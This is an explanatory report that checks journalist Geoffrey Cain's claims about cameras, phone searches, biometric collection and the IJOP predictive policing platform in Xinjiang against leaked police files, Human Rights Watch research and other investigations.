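# Geoffrey Cain's account of AI, facial recognition and predictive policing in Xinjiang

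## Who is Geoffrey Cain, and what does his account rest on?

Geoffrey Cain is an American investigative journalist who has written and testified about the policing of Xinjiang, in northwestern China. He argues that the Chinese authorities combined cameras, facial and voice recognition, phone data and police records to watch the region's Muslim minorities, and that police decided whom to detain partly by using software that analysed this data. He made this argument in *The Perfect Police State* (2021) and repeated it to the US Congress in November 2021 and June 2023. Cain saw little of this himself. Most of what he reports comes from people who had left Xinjiang, so his account depends heavily on who they were and when they left.

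### Xinjiang and the camps

Xinjiang is the homeland of the Uyghurs. The historian Eric Schluessel, in *A Review of "The Perfect Police State" by Geoffrey Cain*, puts their number at roughly eleven million; most are Muslim, and their language is close to Turkish. In July 2009 Uyghurs in Urumqi, the regional capital, protested against cultural restrictions and economic inequality. The protests began peacefully but ended in ethnic riots that killed 197 people, according to *President Xi's panopticon*, Tom Miller's (2021) review of Cain's book for the Spectator. The government responded with more police and more surveillance. In May 2014 it launched what it called a Strike Hard Campaign against terrorism. Bombers also struck an Urumqi market that year. Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so loosely that a veil or an "abnormal" beard can be enough, as the advocacy group Human Rights Watch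 points out in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

Repression turned into mass detention in 2016 and 2017. Chen Quanguo, who arrived from Tibet as Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary in August 2016, covered the region with "convenience police stations", small street-corner posts that also serve as checkpoints. Officials began holding people in camps without charge or trial and drilling them in Party doctrine. Cain calls the camps concentration camps, and Human Rights Watch calls them "political education" camps. Since October 2018 Beijing has described them as voluntary vocational centres, according to Radio Free Asia (2020), a broadcaster funded by the US government. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch put the number of people detained at tens of thousands, and in 2019 at up to one million. Cain uses a figure of 1.8 million.

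Predictive policing means using data to pick out people or places for police attention before any crime has occurred. The Xinjiang police do this with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and flags some of them by sending officials a notice that names the person to look into.

### How Cain did his reporting

Cain had reported from Asia and the Middle East for twelve years, according to his biography at The Daily Beast, and had written a book about Samsung. He usually wrote about authoritarian governments and their technology. In a 2021 book talk, WETA's *The Perfect Police State*, he said that he began researching Xinjiang in 2016 and 2017, when Uyghur friends in Thailand and South Korea told him about relatives who had disappeared. The Fund for Investigative Journalism gave him a grant, and PublicAffairs published the resulting book on 29 June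 2021.

He described his evidence most fully that November, in written testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there. Between August 2017 and February 2021, Cain explains in *Techno-Authoritarianism* (2021), he interviewed 168 people in China, Turkey and Kyrgyzstan. He calls all 168 "Uyghur and Kazakh refugees". Yet his own list takes in American and European diplomats, Chinese government officials and academics, alongside former detainees, detainees' relatives, Uyghurs who had worked for Chinese technology firms, and former intelligence operatives. He gives no breakdown, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 168 had been inside a camp or had worked on surveillance software. (He also dates his own book to June 2020, a year too early.)

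Cain went to Xinjiang several times, most recently in December 2017. He visited Kashgar, which he calls the Uyghur heartland, and Urumqi, and within three days the authorities detained him and asked him to leave. He came back from that trip mostly with impressions. In a radio interview, WGLT's *'The Perfect Police State' Paints A Picture Of The Surveillance China Uses* (2021), he recalled people who kept their heads down, walked quickly and showed no emotion. A Uyghur assistant, one of the few people in Xinjiang who could still talk to him, compared the place to a panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether the guard is watching them. In 2018 Cain moved to Turkey, home to the largest community of Uyghur exiles, and did most of his interviews from there over the next three years.

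### Three witnesses, and what they could have seen

"Maysem" is a pseudonym for a woman from Kashgar, in her thirties when Cain testified, who took a master's degree in Ankara. The authorities held her for about a week when she was home in 2016, before she got back to Turkey. Cain obscured some details of her story because she believed her whole family had since gone into a camp.

"Irfan", another pseudonym, was an IT manager at a large Chinese telecommunications company in Urumqi, his home town. His teams set up networks of surveillance cameras across the city under contract to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police ministry. He left the company in 2015.

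Cain uses Yusupjan Ahmet's real name because Yusupjan had already told his story to the press. Yusupjan says he spied on fellow Uyghurs for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, after officers tortured and threatened his mother. According to Cain, he defected in 2018. In November 2020 a gunman shot and wounded him in Istanbul. The South China Morning Post's *Uygur man who claims he was forced to be an informer* notes that Turkish media also covered the attack. His story varies a little between accounts. Cain writes that the authorities caught him when he was setting out for Afghanistan to become a jihadist fighter, while Radio Free Asia, drawing on an earlier Al Jazeera interview, says he was trying to fly to the Middle East.

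All three are plausible witnesses to some of what Cain describes, but the IJOP arrived late in the period each could have witnessed. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018) uses company statements and government notices to date the system. CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract to build a big data programme that would flag unusual behaviour and predict terrorism. The Xinjiang police posted procurement notices for the IJOP from August 2016, and Kashgar seems to have been one of the first areas to use it regularly.

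Irfan had left his job by then, so he can speak about the earlier camera networks and the companies that built them, but he had no inside view of the platform. Maysem was detained very close to the platform's start, in September 2016 according to Cain's WETA talk and "late 2016" according to his testimony. The platform may have played a part in her case, but she was hardly in a position to know. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch said in 2018 that most people in Xinjiang were not aware of the programme. Ahmet's job was to inform on people, and he told Radio Free Asia that he had been spying on exiles abroad since 2012. Nothing Cain attributes to him in the testimony concerns the IJOP.

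Cain relies on other people for his account of how the platform works. He describes them as "former Uyghur technology workers, from major Chinese companies", but does not name them or their employers, or say how many there were. He lists Huawei, Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii among the firms behind the wider surveillance. Human Rights Watch, however, traced the IJOP to a subsidiary of CETC, and it is unclear whether any of Cain's workers had been there. In the WETA talk he added that he had obtained leaked documents, and that the workers did not fully understand how the system operated. Cain had good reason to protect such people, since Irfan, for one, feared prison or even execution if he had to return to China. But their anonymity makes his most important source on the technology the hardest for outsiders to check.

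### How independent is the evidence?

Most of the interviewees came to Cain through the Uyghur activist Abduweli Ayup, according to Schluessel. Ayup is a linguist who went to prison in 2013 for opening Uyghur-language kindergartens. He has lived in Norway since 2019 and runs a human rights nonprofit there, according to The New York Review of Books. Cain describes him as an assistant and partner who "collaborated deeply" on the book. Ayup had ties to two of Cain's three main witnesses, Maysem and Ahmet. Cain says Ayup told him about Maysem. Ayup had known Ahmet for many years. He encouraged Ahmet to go to the media and introduced Al Jazeera's reporters to him in 2018, the Indian news agency ANI reported.

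People with family in Xinjiang have good reason to distrust a reporter they don't know, so a reporter who wants to reach them needs help from somebody they trust. Cain told the commission that the refugees "all told similar stories", but their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had come to him by separate routes. People whose experience had been milder, or who did not want to speak out, were also probably less likely to come to him at all.

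Cain tried to test what he heard. He spent three months on fact-checking, with a professional fact-checker and another journalist. They compared the interviews with published accounts by other refugees, academics and reporters, looked for the camps on satellite images, and went through company press releases, official reports and Chinese-language media. Satellite images are a real check because they can show that a building stands where a witness put it. Comparison with published research is a weaker check, because Cain or his witnesses could have read that research. By 2021 Human Rights Watch had been publishing on the IJOP for three years. In 2019, for example, its researchers found that the police app treated "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious, and in Cain's testimony people also come under suspicion over which door they used. He may well have heard this separately from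 his technology workers, but checking for consistency with earlier reports cannot establish that he did.

### Two descriptions of the sources

Cain described his sources differently when he testified again in June 2023, to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Cain's *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China's AI Totalitarianism* (2023) is mostly an argument about American policy on chips, apps and AI standards, with only a few paragraphs on Xinjiang. In them he says he spent his three years in Turkey tracking down former officers of the Ministry of State Security. He writes that these officers had helped set up the AI surveillance systems in Xinjiang, then became targets of the same systems because they were Uyghurs, and defected. They drew him detailed diagrams of how the systems worked, which he has kept.

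In 2021, Cain attributed the inside account to former technology workers from major Chinese companies. The only intelligence operative he described at any length was Ahmet, an informer. Irfan helped build surveillance networks, but for a telecoms firm working for the police ministry, which is separate from the Ministry of State Security.

Both versions could be true. Cain's 2021 list of interviewees includes former Uyghur intelligence operatives, in the plural, and he may have kept the most exposed of them out of view. Or he may have conflated two groups of people in a short statement to senators. The diagrams would help settle this, but Cain did not reproduce them in his written testimony. He was also less precise with numbers in 2023. He told the senators that 1.8 million detainees made up "about one-tenth" of Xinjiang's minority population, but the figures he gave in 2021, 1.8 million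 out of about 11 million, come to roughly one in six. The 2021 testimony is the better guide to both his sources and his numbers.

### What reviewers made of the book

Schluessel, who teaches modern Chinese history at George Washington University, reviewed the book warmly. He calls the main interviewees "a surprising mix of well-informed insiders" and reads their stories as a tragedy of errors, in which officials and companies kept committing themselves to bad policy without anyone designing the whole. He also praises Cain for not ascribing precise motives to China's leaders without supporting documents. Cain is less careful when he speaks. He ascribed a motive to President Xi Jinping when he told the WETA audience that Xi needs "a terrorist boogeyman inside his borders to consolidate power". The book also makes some unqualified claims. Kirkus Reviews quotes its statement that China's goal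 was "to erase one people's identity, culture, and history".

Miller was more critical. He thinks the book is valuable because it ties together separate threads of reporting on Xinjiang, and he finds Cain especially good on how the region became a laboratory for surveillance. But he notes that Cain relies heavily on earlier correspondents and researchers, adding some new stories of his own. That is hard to reconcile with Cain's claim to the Senate in 2023 that he was "among the first people to document and expose" the surveillance state. Human Rights Watch had described the IJOP more than three years before the book came out.

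Miller also thinks that Cain has little experience of China and that his writing shows it. Cain writes that the country "completed its project of national revival" in 2020, but the official target is 2049. Miller also mocks the scenes in which police harass Uyghurs for driving to the grocery store or buying a six-pack of beer, which to him sound like the American Midwest. Those scenes come from the prologue, where Cain narrates a typical day in the second person without attributing it to a particular witness. The wrong date for national revival doesn't undermine what Irfan says about cameras in Urumqi, but it is a reason to be warier of Cain's generalisations about China, and of the prologue, than of the passages in which an identifiable person describes their own experience.

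Miller complained in July 2021 that Cain would not say whether Beijing was committing genocide. Miller was reviewing the book and may be right that Cain avoids the question there, but Cain has answered it plainly elsewhere. The next month, in an interview with Sebastian Strangio for The Diplomat, a magazine about Asian affairs, Cain distinguished Xinjiang from the death camps of the twentieth century, pointed to the forced sterilisation of women, and concluded that "under international law, China has committed genocide". He gave the same answer that year to the podcaster Isabelle Roughol, in *How China perfected the police state*. In November he spoke a little more cautiously to the congressional commission, describing "the beginnings of genocide".

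## What does Cain say was collected, and do other records agree?

Much of what Cain says about how the authorities gathered information can be checked against leaked police files, procurement papers and interviews with former officials. These sources support his main points and usually give more detail. He is less reliable on how the technology worked, and he says little about the phone searches, which are among the best documented parts of the surveillance.

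### Cameras and face matching

Irfan joined the telecoms company in 2007, after a friend with access to the mayor of Urumqi recommended him. In *The Rise of China's State Surveillance Machinery*, an extract from his book, Cain describes how Irfan's small team used city data to decide where to put cameras. They picked street corners, alleys and places known for speeding or purse-snatching, then connected the cameras by optic cable to police buildings, where officers watched the city from a control room. Irfan believed he was helping to fight ordinary crime.

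In 2010 and 2011 Irfan and his colleagues began to see how software could identify the faces on their screens, but they had too little data to make it work. Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It compares the new list with lists made from stored photographs, often from identity cards, scores each comparison, and reports a match if a score passes a set threshold. Confirming that a traveller is the person on her ID card takes one comparison, but identifying a stranger in a crowd means comparing her face with every stored photograph. Without a good library of named photographs, the software can't identify the faces a camera records. Irfan blamed state secrecy for the shortage and called the technology "useless" without more data.

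Kang (2025) interviewed three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government and remembered the same problem, for the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*. They said that the police databases were unconnected in 2009, and that after that year's riots officials set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies. Irfan told Cain that corporations, not the government, provided the solution, whereas the engineers describe a government project for which companies competed. These accounts are compatible if the companies held the data and the government demanded it. Irfan's complaint is harder to reconcile with Cain's testimony to Congress that Irfan had witnessed the rollout of face and voice recognition from 2010 to 2015. Urumqi probably had a large camera network for some years before it had face matching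 that worked well.

Cain is wrong about where the improvement came from. He writes that in 2015 Microsoft Research Asia, in Beijing, produced ResNet, "a new AI-powered facial recognition system" with 152 layers, which beat Google at identifying faces. ResNet was a general design for image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports tests of it on ImageNet and COCO, two standard collections of photographs of everyday things. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Researchers had found that beyond a certain depth, extra layers made the results worse. The Microsoft team added shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past them unchanged. If the input is *x* and the layers compute *F(x)*, the output is *F(x)* + *x*. *Fathom* (2016), a paper on deep-learning benchmarks,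 explains that the layers therefore only have to learn the difference between input and output. ResNet won that year's ImageNet classification contest with an error rate of 3.57 percent, but the contest tested naming what is in a photograph, not identifying faces.

Developers can train a network like ResNet on faces, so it may well have helped improve face recognition. Cain also reports that Sun Jian, who led the work, then moved to Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company. But Cain offers no evidence in the extract that Xinjiang's cameras used ResNet.

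The best evidence on what those cameras could do comes from Shawan, a county of about 200,000 people in northern Xinjiang. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* draws on nearly 400 pages of planning papers and contracts from 2017. Officials wanted 4,791 networked cameras, but planned only 70 facial recognition units, to be put in crowded places with clear entrances and exits, including mosques and bus and train stations. This is consistent with Cain's account of a camera catching a man praying at a mosque. However, the plan fits less well with his 2023 Senate testimony, which described police cameras "covering every possible square inch of the region". Most of Shawan's cameras would have filmed people without identifying them on the spot. The papers also partly describe what officials hoped to build. For example, they called for 77 convenience police stations,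 and the county put up 42 in 2017. Still, ChinaFile found from later notices and state media that the Shawan police had bought and switched on significant parts of the system.

The Shawan software was supposed to check a face against 300,000 targeted people in 0.8 seconds. A list that long makes errors hard to avoid. If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in a million comparisons, someone not on the list would still have about a one-in-four chance of setting off a false alarm each time the software checked her face. Technicians could raise the threshold for a match, but then they would miss more of the people they were looking for. A former Xinjiang police officer told Kang that the cameras often misidentified people, which he discovered when he checked their ID cards.

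Police in Urumqi seem to have allowed for this. The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China’s Uyghur Minority* (2021) includes a screenshot from an officer's phone showing five possible matches for one face, the best rated 95.58 percent. The instruction beside it was to arrest the man immediately if he was the right person and otherwise to collect information, so the officer still had to make the identification.

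### Checkpoints

In the prologue to Cain's book, which WGLT reprinted, a resident has to scan an ID card in front of armed guards to enter a petrol station or a grocery shop. The resident may go in if a display shows the word "trustworthy", but anyone who comes up as "untrustworthy" has to answer to the police. The resident also drives past a dozen convenience police stations on the way to work and another dozen on the way home.

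Vera Zhou described a similar experience to a former teacher, who wrote the ChinaFile article. Zhou belongs to the Hui, a Chinese Muslim group, and was a student at the University of Washington. While she was visiting home in Kuytun in 2017, police noticed that she had used a virtual private network, a tool for getting round internet censorship, to reach websites such as her university email. They held her for several months, then released her on a kind of probation. In the summer of 2019, she scanned her ID card and looked into the camera at a shopping mall, and an alarm went off because she had left her permitted area. Guards pulled her aside, but officials in her neighbourhood let her go with a warning.

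That day she had forgotten to pretend that she had left her card at home and act like a rich student from the Han majority who couldn't be bothered with face scans. This trick could only work if guards waved through people who looked Han, so the checkpoints were not as automatic as Cain suggests in his prologue, or equally strict with everyone.

Cain's dozen police stations are plausible, at least in a city. ChinaFile counts more than 7,700 stations across Xinjiang, and one Urumqi precinct, Qidaowan, had 40 for about 30,000 people. The "trustworthy" display is harder to confirm. The Intercept found that police sorted residents into trustworthy, normal and untrustworthy, but neither it nor ChinaFile describes a screen that showed the word at a shop door. Cain's unattributed prologue is the only source for that detail.

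Baimurat, a Kazakh who worked as a police contractor in the town of Qitai, described carrying out the checks in an interview posted online after he fled to Kazakhstan in 2019. When he scanned someone's ID card and phone, his handheld device showed whether the person had worn a veil, installed WhatsApp or travelled to Kazakhstan. He also spent long shifts watching camera monitors, and his superiors punished contractors who missed an alert. The region hired 90,000 such contractors at the start of 2017. Baimurat's account suggests that both people and software watched residents, whereas Cain told Congress that people in Xinjiang felt watched "not by humans, but by crude software systems".

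The authorities also tracked where people went. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected online database with the ID numbers, ethnicity and locations of 2.6 million people in Xinjiang. It contained constantly updated GPS coordinates and notes on the mosques, hotels and restaurants that people had recently visited, according to paNOW's *Exposed Chinese database shows depth of surveillance state*. EFF, an American digital rights group, concluded that the surveillance was real but questioned the competence of whoever left the database open to anyone.

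### Phones

From April 2013 to August 2015, Irfan's office collected metadata from WeChat, China's main messaging app. Metadata shows who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. It is enough to map a person's friends and relatives. The office then received orders to search the messages too. The software searched for words such as "bomb", "gun" and "Koran". It also labelled people, flagging one man as someone who might have a drinking problem and another as having the marks of a thief. Irfan could not tell how the software produced these labels, and many seemed random to him.

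Irfan can only have seen the start of this, because he lost his position that year. Cain attributes all of it to AI, but a program can search messages for a fixed list of words without AI. Deciding from someone's texts that he is probably a thief would take a more complex method, and neither Cain nor Irfan explains what it was.

The Urumqi police database broadly supports Irfan's account. The police collected close to 11 million text messages, 11.8 million call records and seven million phone contacts in just under two years. For WeChat, the database has only references in police reports and in program code, which also mentions a list of "high-risk words". The reports leave little doubt that police could access WeChat data. In one exercise, officers used WeChat location data to follow a colleague around the city while he played a suspect, and they apparently read his messages about lunch.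 But the police reports date from 2015 to 2019, so they can't confirm what Irfan's office was doing in 2013.

Cain says little about the apps and devices that searched the files on people's phones. He does not mention them in either of his written testimonies, and when he discusses phones in the WGLT interview and the extract about Irfan, he talks about WeChat. This gap is surprising because researchers have taken some of these apps apart and seen exactly what they did.

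Urumqi police forced residents to install an app called Jingwang Weishi. It identified files by their hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and even a slight change to a file changes its hash. The app calculated the hash of each file on the phone, looked for it on a police list, and reported any match to the authorities. It did not analyse what was said or shown in recordings and videos, so it could find only exact copies of files the police already knew about.

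Human Rights Watch (2023) analysed the list, which contained about 50,000 files that police considered "violent and terrorist". The list was in the same leaked database that The Intercept had reported on, along with the app's search results. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, the app ran nearly 11 million searches on 1.2 million phones in a city of 3.5 million people. It found listed files on about 1,400 of the phones, or roughly one in 860.

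Human Rights Watch emphasised that common religious material, such as readings of the Quran, made up 57 percent of the roughly 1,000 different files found. But only 12 percent of the 1,400 flagged phones had such material, while nearly 42 percent had something violent or gruesome, a broad category because the police list included beheadings by Mexican drug cartels as well as Islamic State videos. Almost half the phones had files that the researchers could not identify. The list did treat ordinary religious practice as terrorism, but religious recordings account for fewer of the flagged phones than the 57 percent figure might suggest.

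The list is very likely genuine. Its hashes match those the Open Technology Fund, an American internet freedom organisation, found in Jingwang Weishi in 2018. All but 29 of the hashes also appear in Fengcai, an app that border police installed on travellers' phones and that the New York Times examined in 2019.

At checkpoints, police plugged phones into devices they called "anti-terrorism swords". These copied contacts and text messages and checked pictures, videos and documents against a list of banned items. In one week of April 2018, officers in Qidaowan searched the phones of 2,057 people this way, scanned the faces of 935, and found no suspects. Police reports record complaints from residents whose phones had been checked three times in a night, and some people switched to older phones to avoid the trouble. These reports support Cain's claim that Uyghurs lived under constant surveillance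 better than the imagined shopper in his prologue does.

### DNA, faces and voices

Cain told Congress in 2021 that China had used biometric data collection to oppress people in Xinjiang, but he did not describe how officials collected the data. Human Rights Watch had described the process in December 2017, using official guidelines found on the Aksu city government's website. Officials were to collect photographs, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from every resident aged 12 to 65. There was no age limit for "focus personnel", people whom the authorities regarded as a threat, or for their families. Party officials and police took the photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, often on home visits. Health workers took blood during a free check-up programme called Physicals for All, and sent the blood cards to the county police for DNA profiling.

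State media said that 18.8 million people took part in the check-ups in 2017. Xinjiang has about 15 million Muslims, so the programme must have reached many Han residents too. Cain therefore described it too narrowly when he told senators that police had gathered genetic data on "the minority Uyghur population". However, the 18.8 million figure counts participants, not DNA samples. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether participants knew that the police would get their DNA.

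The Urumqi files contradict Chinese authorities' insistence that Physicals for All was purely a health programme. Staff often ran it from convenience police stations, and officials reported or fined people who failed to provide their data. One document describes plans to give returning students a "physical checkup" using the IJOP and to report any suspicious labels to the national security team.

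The collection of voice samples is less well documented. The 2017 guidelines do not list them, although their list ends with "and others". The Intercept reports that the check-ups included analysis of people's voices, which supports Cain's claim that the authorities collected them. Cain's testimony about Irfan also implies that police had working voice recognition in Urumqi between 2010 and 2015, which The Intercept's report does not show.

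### The companies

In his 2021 testimony, Cain did not say what Huawei, Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii had each supplied. He pointed out that the US Commerce Department had sanctioned every firm that Irfan described, but he also complained that the department's reports on sanctions "sometimes" lack detail about the reasons. The sanctions are therefore weak evidence about any particular firm.

There is more evidence about Megvii. Shawan's planners based their system on its Face++ software, and the trade publication IPVM found that Megvii and Huawei worked together on a "Uighur alarm" to pick out Uyghur faces on video. Megvii says its only business in Xinjiang is selling face-registration systems that connect hotels to the police. The Shawan papers don't disprove this, because the contract went to another company, Shenzhen Jiaxinjie Technology.

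Cain's testimonies do not mention Landasoft, the Chinese firm whose software produced the Urumqi database. Kang reports that Landasoft's software powered the IJOP. Human Rights Watch had traced the IJOP to a CETC subsidiary, and in 2023 still described the relationships among Xinjiang's police systems as unclear.

In 2023 Cain also accused American companies, giving two examples. The first was Thermo Fisher, which he said had sold DNA equipment directly to the Xinjiang police. Human Rights Watch had found in 2017 that the company supplied the police with sequencers, machines that read DNA. Thermo Fisher replied at the time that it could not monitor how customers used all its products. Kang found that until August 2025 the company was still advertising DNA kits to Chinese police on its website as designed for a population that included "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The company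 says it follows export control policies.

Cain's other example, Microsoft Research Asia, is weaker. He says it trained people who later founded or ran Megvii, SenseTime and iFlyTek, a voice-recognition company. Even if it did, a laboratory does not take part in surveillance just because its former researchers later do. Kang has better evidence about Microsoft. Xinjiang's police systems ran on Microsoft's server and database software, and Landasoft opened an account with its cloud service in 2018. Microsoft says Landasoft signed up through a self-service portal and that any Landasoft data has since been deleted.

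Kang goes further than Cain, writing that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. His main example in Xinjiang is IBM. Landasoft was once a licensed seller of i2, IBM's software for police analysts, and leaked emails show that it copied i2 to make its own product. IBM says that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of any i2 sale to the Xinjiang police. IBM is also less directly responsible for a copy than it would be for a sale. Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three largest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until US sanctions stopped them, which supports Cain's remark on the radio that American firms had supplied the chips. Nvidia says that it does not make surveillance systems or work with Chinese police. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it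 uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

These investigations share some of their evidence. The Associated Press investigation began with the Landasoft emails and database, which came from Yael Grauer, the freelance journalist who wrote The Intercept's story, according to an account of the AP's methods posted by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group. Human Rights Watch's phone study also used the Intercept database. If the Landasoft material were misleading, all three would be less reliable. But the AP also relied on procurement records and more than 100 interviews, and the phone list passed the separate check against two apps.

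Cain suggested in 2023 that Congress act against the American firms by requiring public companies to publish their due diligence reports on human rights risks in China, and by making some business activities there a crime. Under his proposal, executives could go to prison for helping a Chinese partner develop "any form of AI" that the Communist Party would likely use for repression. It is hard to see how a court would apply this, because executives would have to predict how the Party will use general-purpose technology such as ResNet, which can learn to recognise cats as readily as faces. A rule about AI would also miss many of the sales that Kang describes, which involved databases, mapping software and hard drives. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, told Kang that sales of this kind fall into a legal "gray area" under existing export rules.

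Politicians have since proposed milder measures. Senator Josh Hawley said in September 2025 that Congress would eventually have to subpoena technology executives, according to Value the Markets' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role*. Two months later, in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The CCP’s Escalating Assault on Democracy and Human Rights* (2025), the committee's Democrats called for stronger export controls, but none of their seven recommendations involves prison for executives. The Democrats add little new evidence about Xinjiang and cite Human Rights Watch for the phone searches. Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China’s surveillance system* attributes more specific proposals to them, including limits on Chinese firms' use of cloud computing, but these are not among the seven recommendations. Prosecutors would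 face a further difficulty with Cain's plan because, as AP News (2025) reported in October 2025, the US government had allowed American firms to sell surveillance technology to China and had even helped them do it.

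## How does Cain say the police platform chose people, and is he right?

Cain described the IJOP to Congress in 2021 as software for predicting crime. He said it took in police reports, camera footage, and criminal and court records. Technology workers told him that the AI used this data to train "a crude, simple algorithm", looked for correlations, and then "determined who was likely to commit a crime". The platform sent a "bump" or "nudge" to the smartphone of a local officer, who investigated or detained the person, often without knowing why the software had picked them. Cain gave three examples of behavior that could trigger this: suddenly taking up exercise, coming home through the front or the back door, and having the flu and being late for work one day.

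Neighbours supplied some of the data. Cain said in the WETA talk that in the summer of 2016 an official told Maysem she was suspicious because she was studying in Turkey, read so many books and had a vivid imagination that her neighbours talked about. Her family had to install a camera in their living room, linked to the police station. In Schluessel's reading of the book, the platform got information from "nosy neighborhood monitors" who tracked changes in people's schedules and habits.

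Much of this model holds up, and Cain's list of sources is, if anything, too short. Human Rights Watch (2018) found police procurement notices showing that the IJOP drew on many kinds of "sensors", including cameras and devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Cain's account of how the platform turned data into a nudge is more doubtful.

Programmers can make software pick people out in two ways. They can write a rule, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, flag the driver", or they can give a program records of past cases and their outcomes and have it find which traits go with which outcomes. A program that learns this way may rely on traits that nobody had thought of, and its users may be unable to say why those traits matter. Cain describes the IJOP as a program that learns. If it instead mostly followed written rules, officials chose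 what counted as suspicious and are more directly to blame for the results.

### Inside the police app

The best evidence on this comes from a phone app that officials used to communicate with the IJOP. The first version came out in December 2016, and the public could download the app until it disappeared from app stores in 2018, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and studied it until February 2019. It hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to see how it worked. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the IJOP's servers. They recreated as many of the app's screens as they could and read the source code for the rest. A man who knew the app recognised it from their screenshots.

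Officials used the app to record personal details, including a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, car, bank account, relatives, and use of any of 51 internet tools, such as WhatsApp and Telegram. When they questioned someone on the street or in a camp, they had to choose from a menu whether the person belonged to one of 36 "person types". The full list in Human Rights Watch's report includes unofficial imams, people who had gone on the hajj without state permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also includes people who had stopped using a smartphone, had too many children, or had sold everything and moved away for no apparent reason. Few of the types have an obvious connection to violence, though one is people who know welding and how to make explosives.

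The central system also sent officials tasks called "investigative missions", which were to look into people who had moved house, stayed abroad too long or used somebody else's ID card, and phones and cars that had gone "off-grid", meaning the system had lost track of them. The official investigated, then filled in a form saying whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should take the matter further. These missions closely resemble Cain's "nudge". Alerts about people passing through checkpoints could be blunter. The code contains three possible instructions for them: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

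Human Rights Watch originally reported, wrongly, that the app used face recognition from Megvii's Face++ software, and BuzzFeed News repeated this. Human Rights Watch later established that the Face++ code in the app did not work, and Megvii says it has no relationship to the IJOP.

### One household's electricity

Unusual electricity use shows how the two models differ. Human Rights Watch says the data comes from household meters, whose numbers officials record on home visits. The IJOP appears to draw on a database of everyone's consumption and sends an alert when a household uses an "unusual" amount. The official who receives the alert sees the dates and the meter reading, asks the household about them, and picks an explanation from a menu. The choices include new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, and no explanation. The official then decides whether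 the police need to investigate in depth, and gives a reason.

In Cain's model, the algorithm would take in the meter reading along with many other facts about the household. It might have found that people the police had previously detained tended to use a lot of electricity and arrive late for work. It would flag the household for fitting this pattern, and the officer would get a nudge without any explanation that made sense to him.

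The app fits the first account better, because it shows the official the reason for the alert, though he may not know why electricity matters. The menu suggests that somebody was worried about people making things at home, perhaps weapons.

Human Rights Watch could not see how the IJOP identified unusual electricity use. It may have used a fixed limit, or compared each household with its own past use. If a home normally uses 200 kilowatt-hours a month, give or take about 30, a simple rule might flag anything above 290, three times the typical variation above the average. Neither method requires machine learning. A program could also learn what is normal for a home of a certain size in a certain season, but it would then be predicting electricity use, not crime. The list of person types includes "abnormal" electricity use twice, once as something the IJOP had flagged and once as something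 officials could apparently enter themselves, without the software.

### Who decided that the back door was suspicious?

Cain mentions the back door more than once, and told the WETA audience that nobody could work out how the AI found a correlation between using it and committing a terrorist crime within a week. The list of person types suggests a simpler explanation. Number 14 is a person who "does not socialize with neighbors, seldom uses front door, and acts suspiciously". Someone designing the system listed this as a reason for suspicion, so no program had to discover it. An official in the field had to notice the habit, or hear about it from a neighbour, and select it from the menu.

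The suspicion may be older than the app. In the same talk, Cain said that Maysem's interrogators asked her why she had come in through the back door the day before. They asked this before her detention in September 2016, and the app's first version came out that December. Cain was speaking off the cuff and may have paraphrased the question, so the timing is weak evidence. Still, in his own story, police officers ask about the door.

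The parallel for exercise is weaker. Officials who visited Muslims at home typically asked whether they owned exercise equipment, according to Human Rights Watch, but taking up exercise is not one of the 36 types. Neither is having the flu or being late for work. The list includes some sudden changes, such as returning to one's home town after a long absence, so a neighbourhood monitor told to watch for changes might also have reported a new exercise routine or lateness for work. A learning algorithm might also have produced these examples, or Cain's sources might have offered them to show how absurd the system could be. Cain does not say in his testimony where each one came from.

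### The software behind the app

Human Rights Watch could examine only the app, and it called the central system "largely a black box". It concluded that much of the IJOP seemed to work through simple "if a, then b" statements, but it was unclear how far the central system used big data algorithms. It gave the example of a rule that alerts officials when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. The system can check this because drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe their ID cards to buy petrol since July 2016.

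The authorities wanted to do more than this. In 2017 CETC and the police set up a big data laboratory in Urumqi. Human Rights Watch inferred from the laboratory's list of research topics that the police hoped to use phone and checkpoint data to predict how people would live and resist. Police rarely need to fund research into something they can already do, so the laboratory is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the IJOP did.

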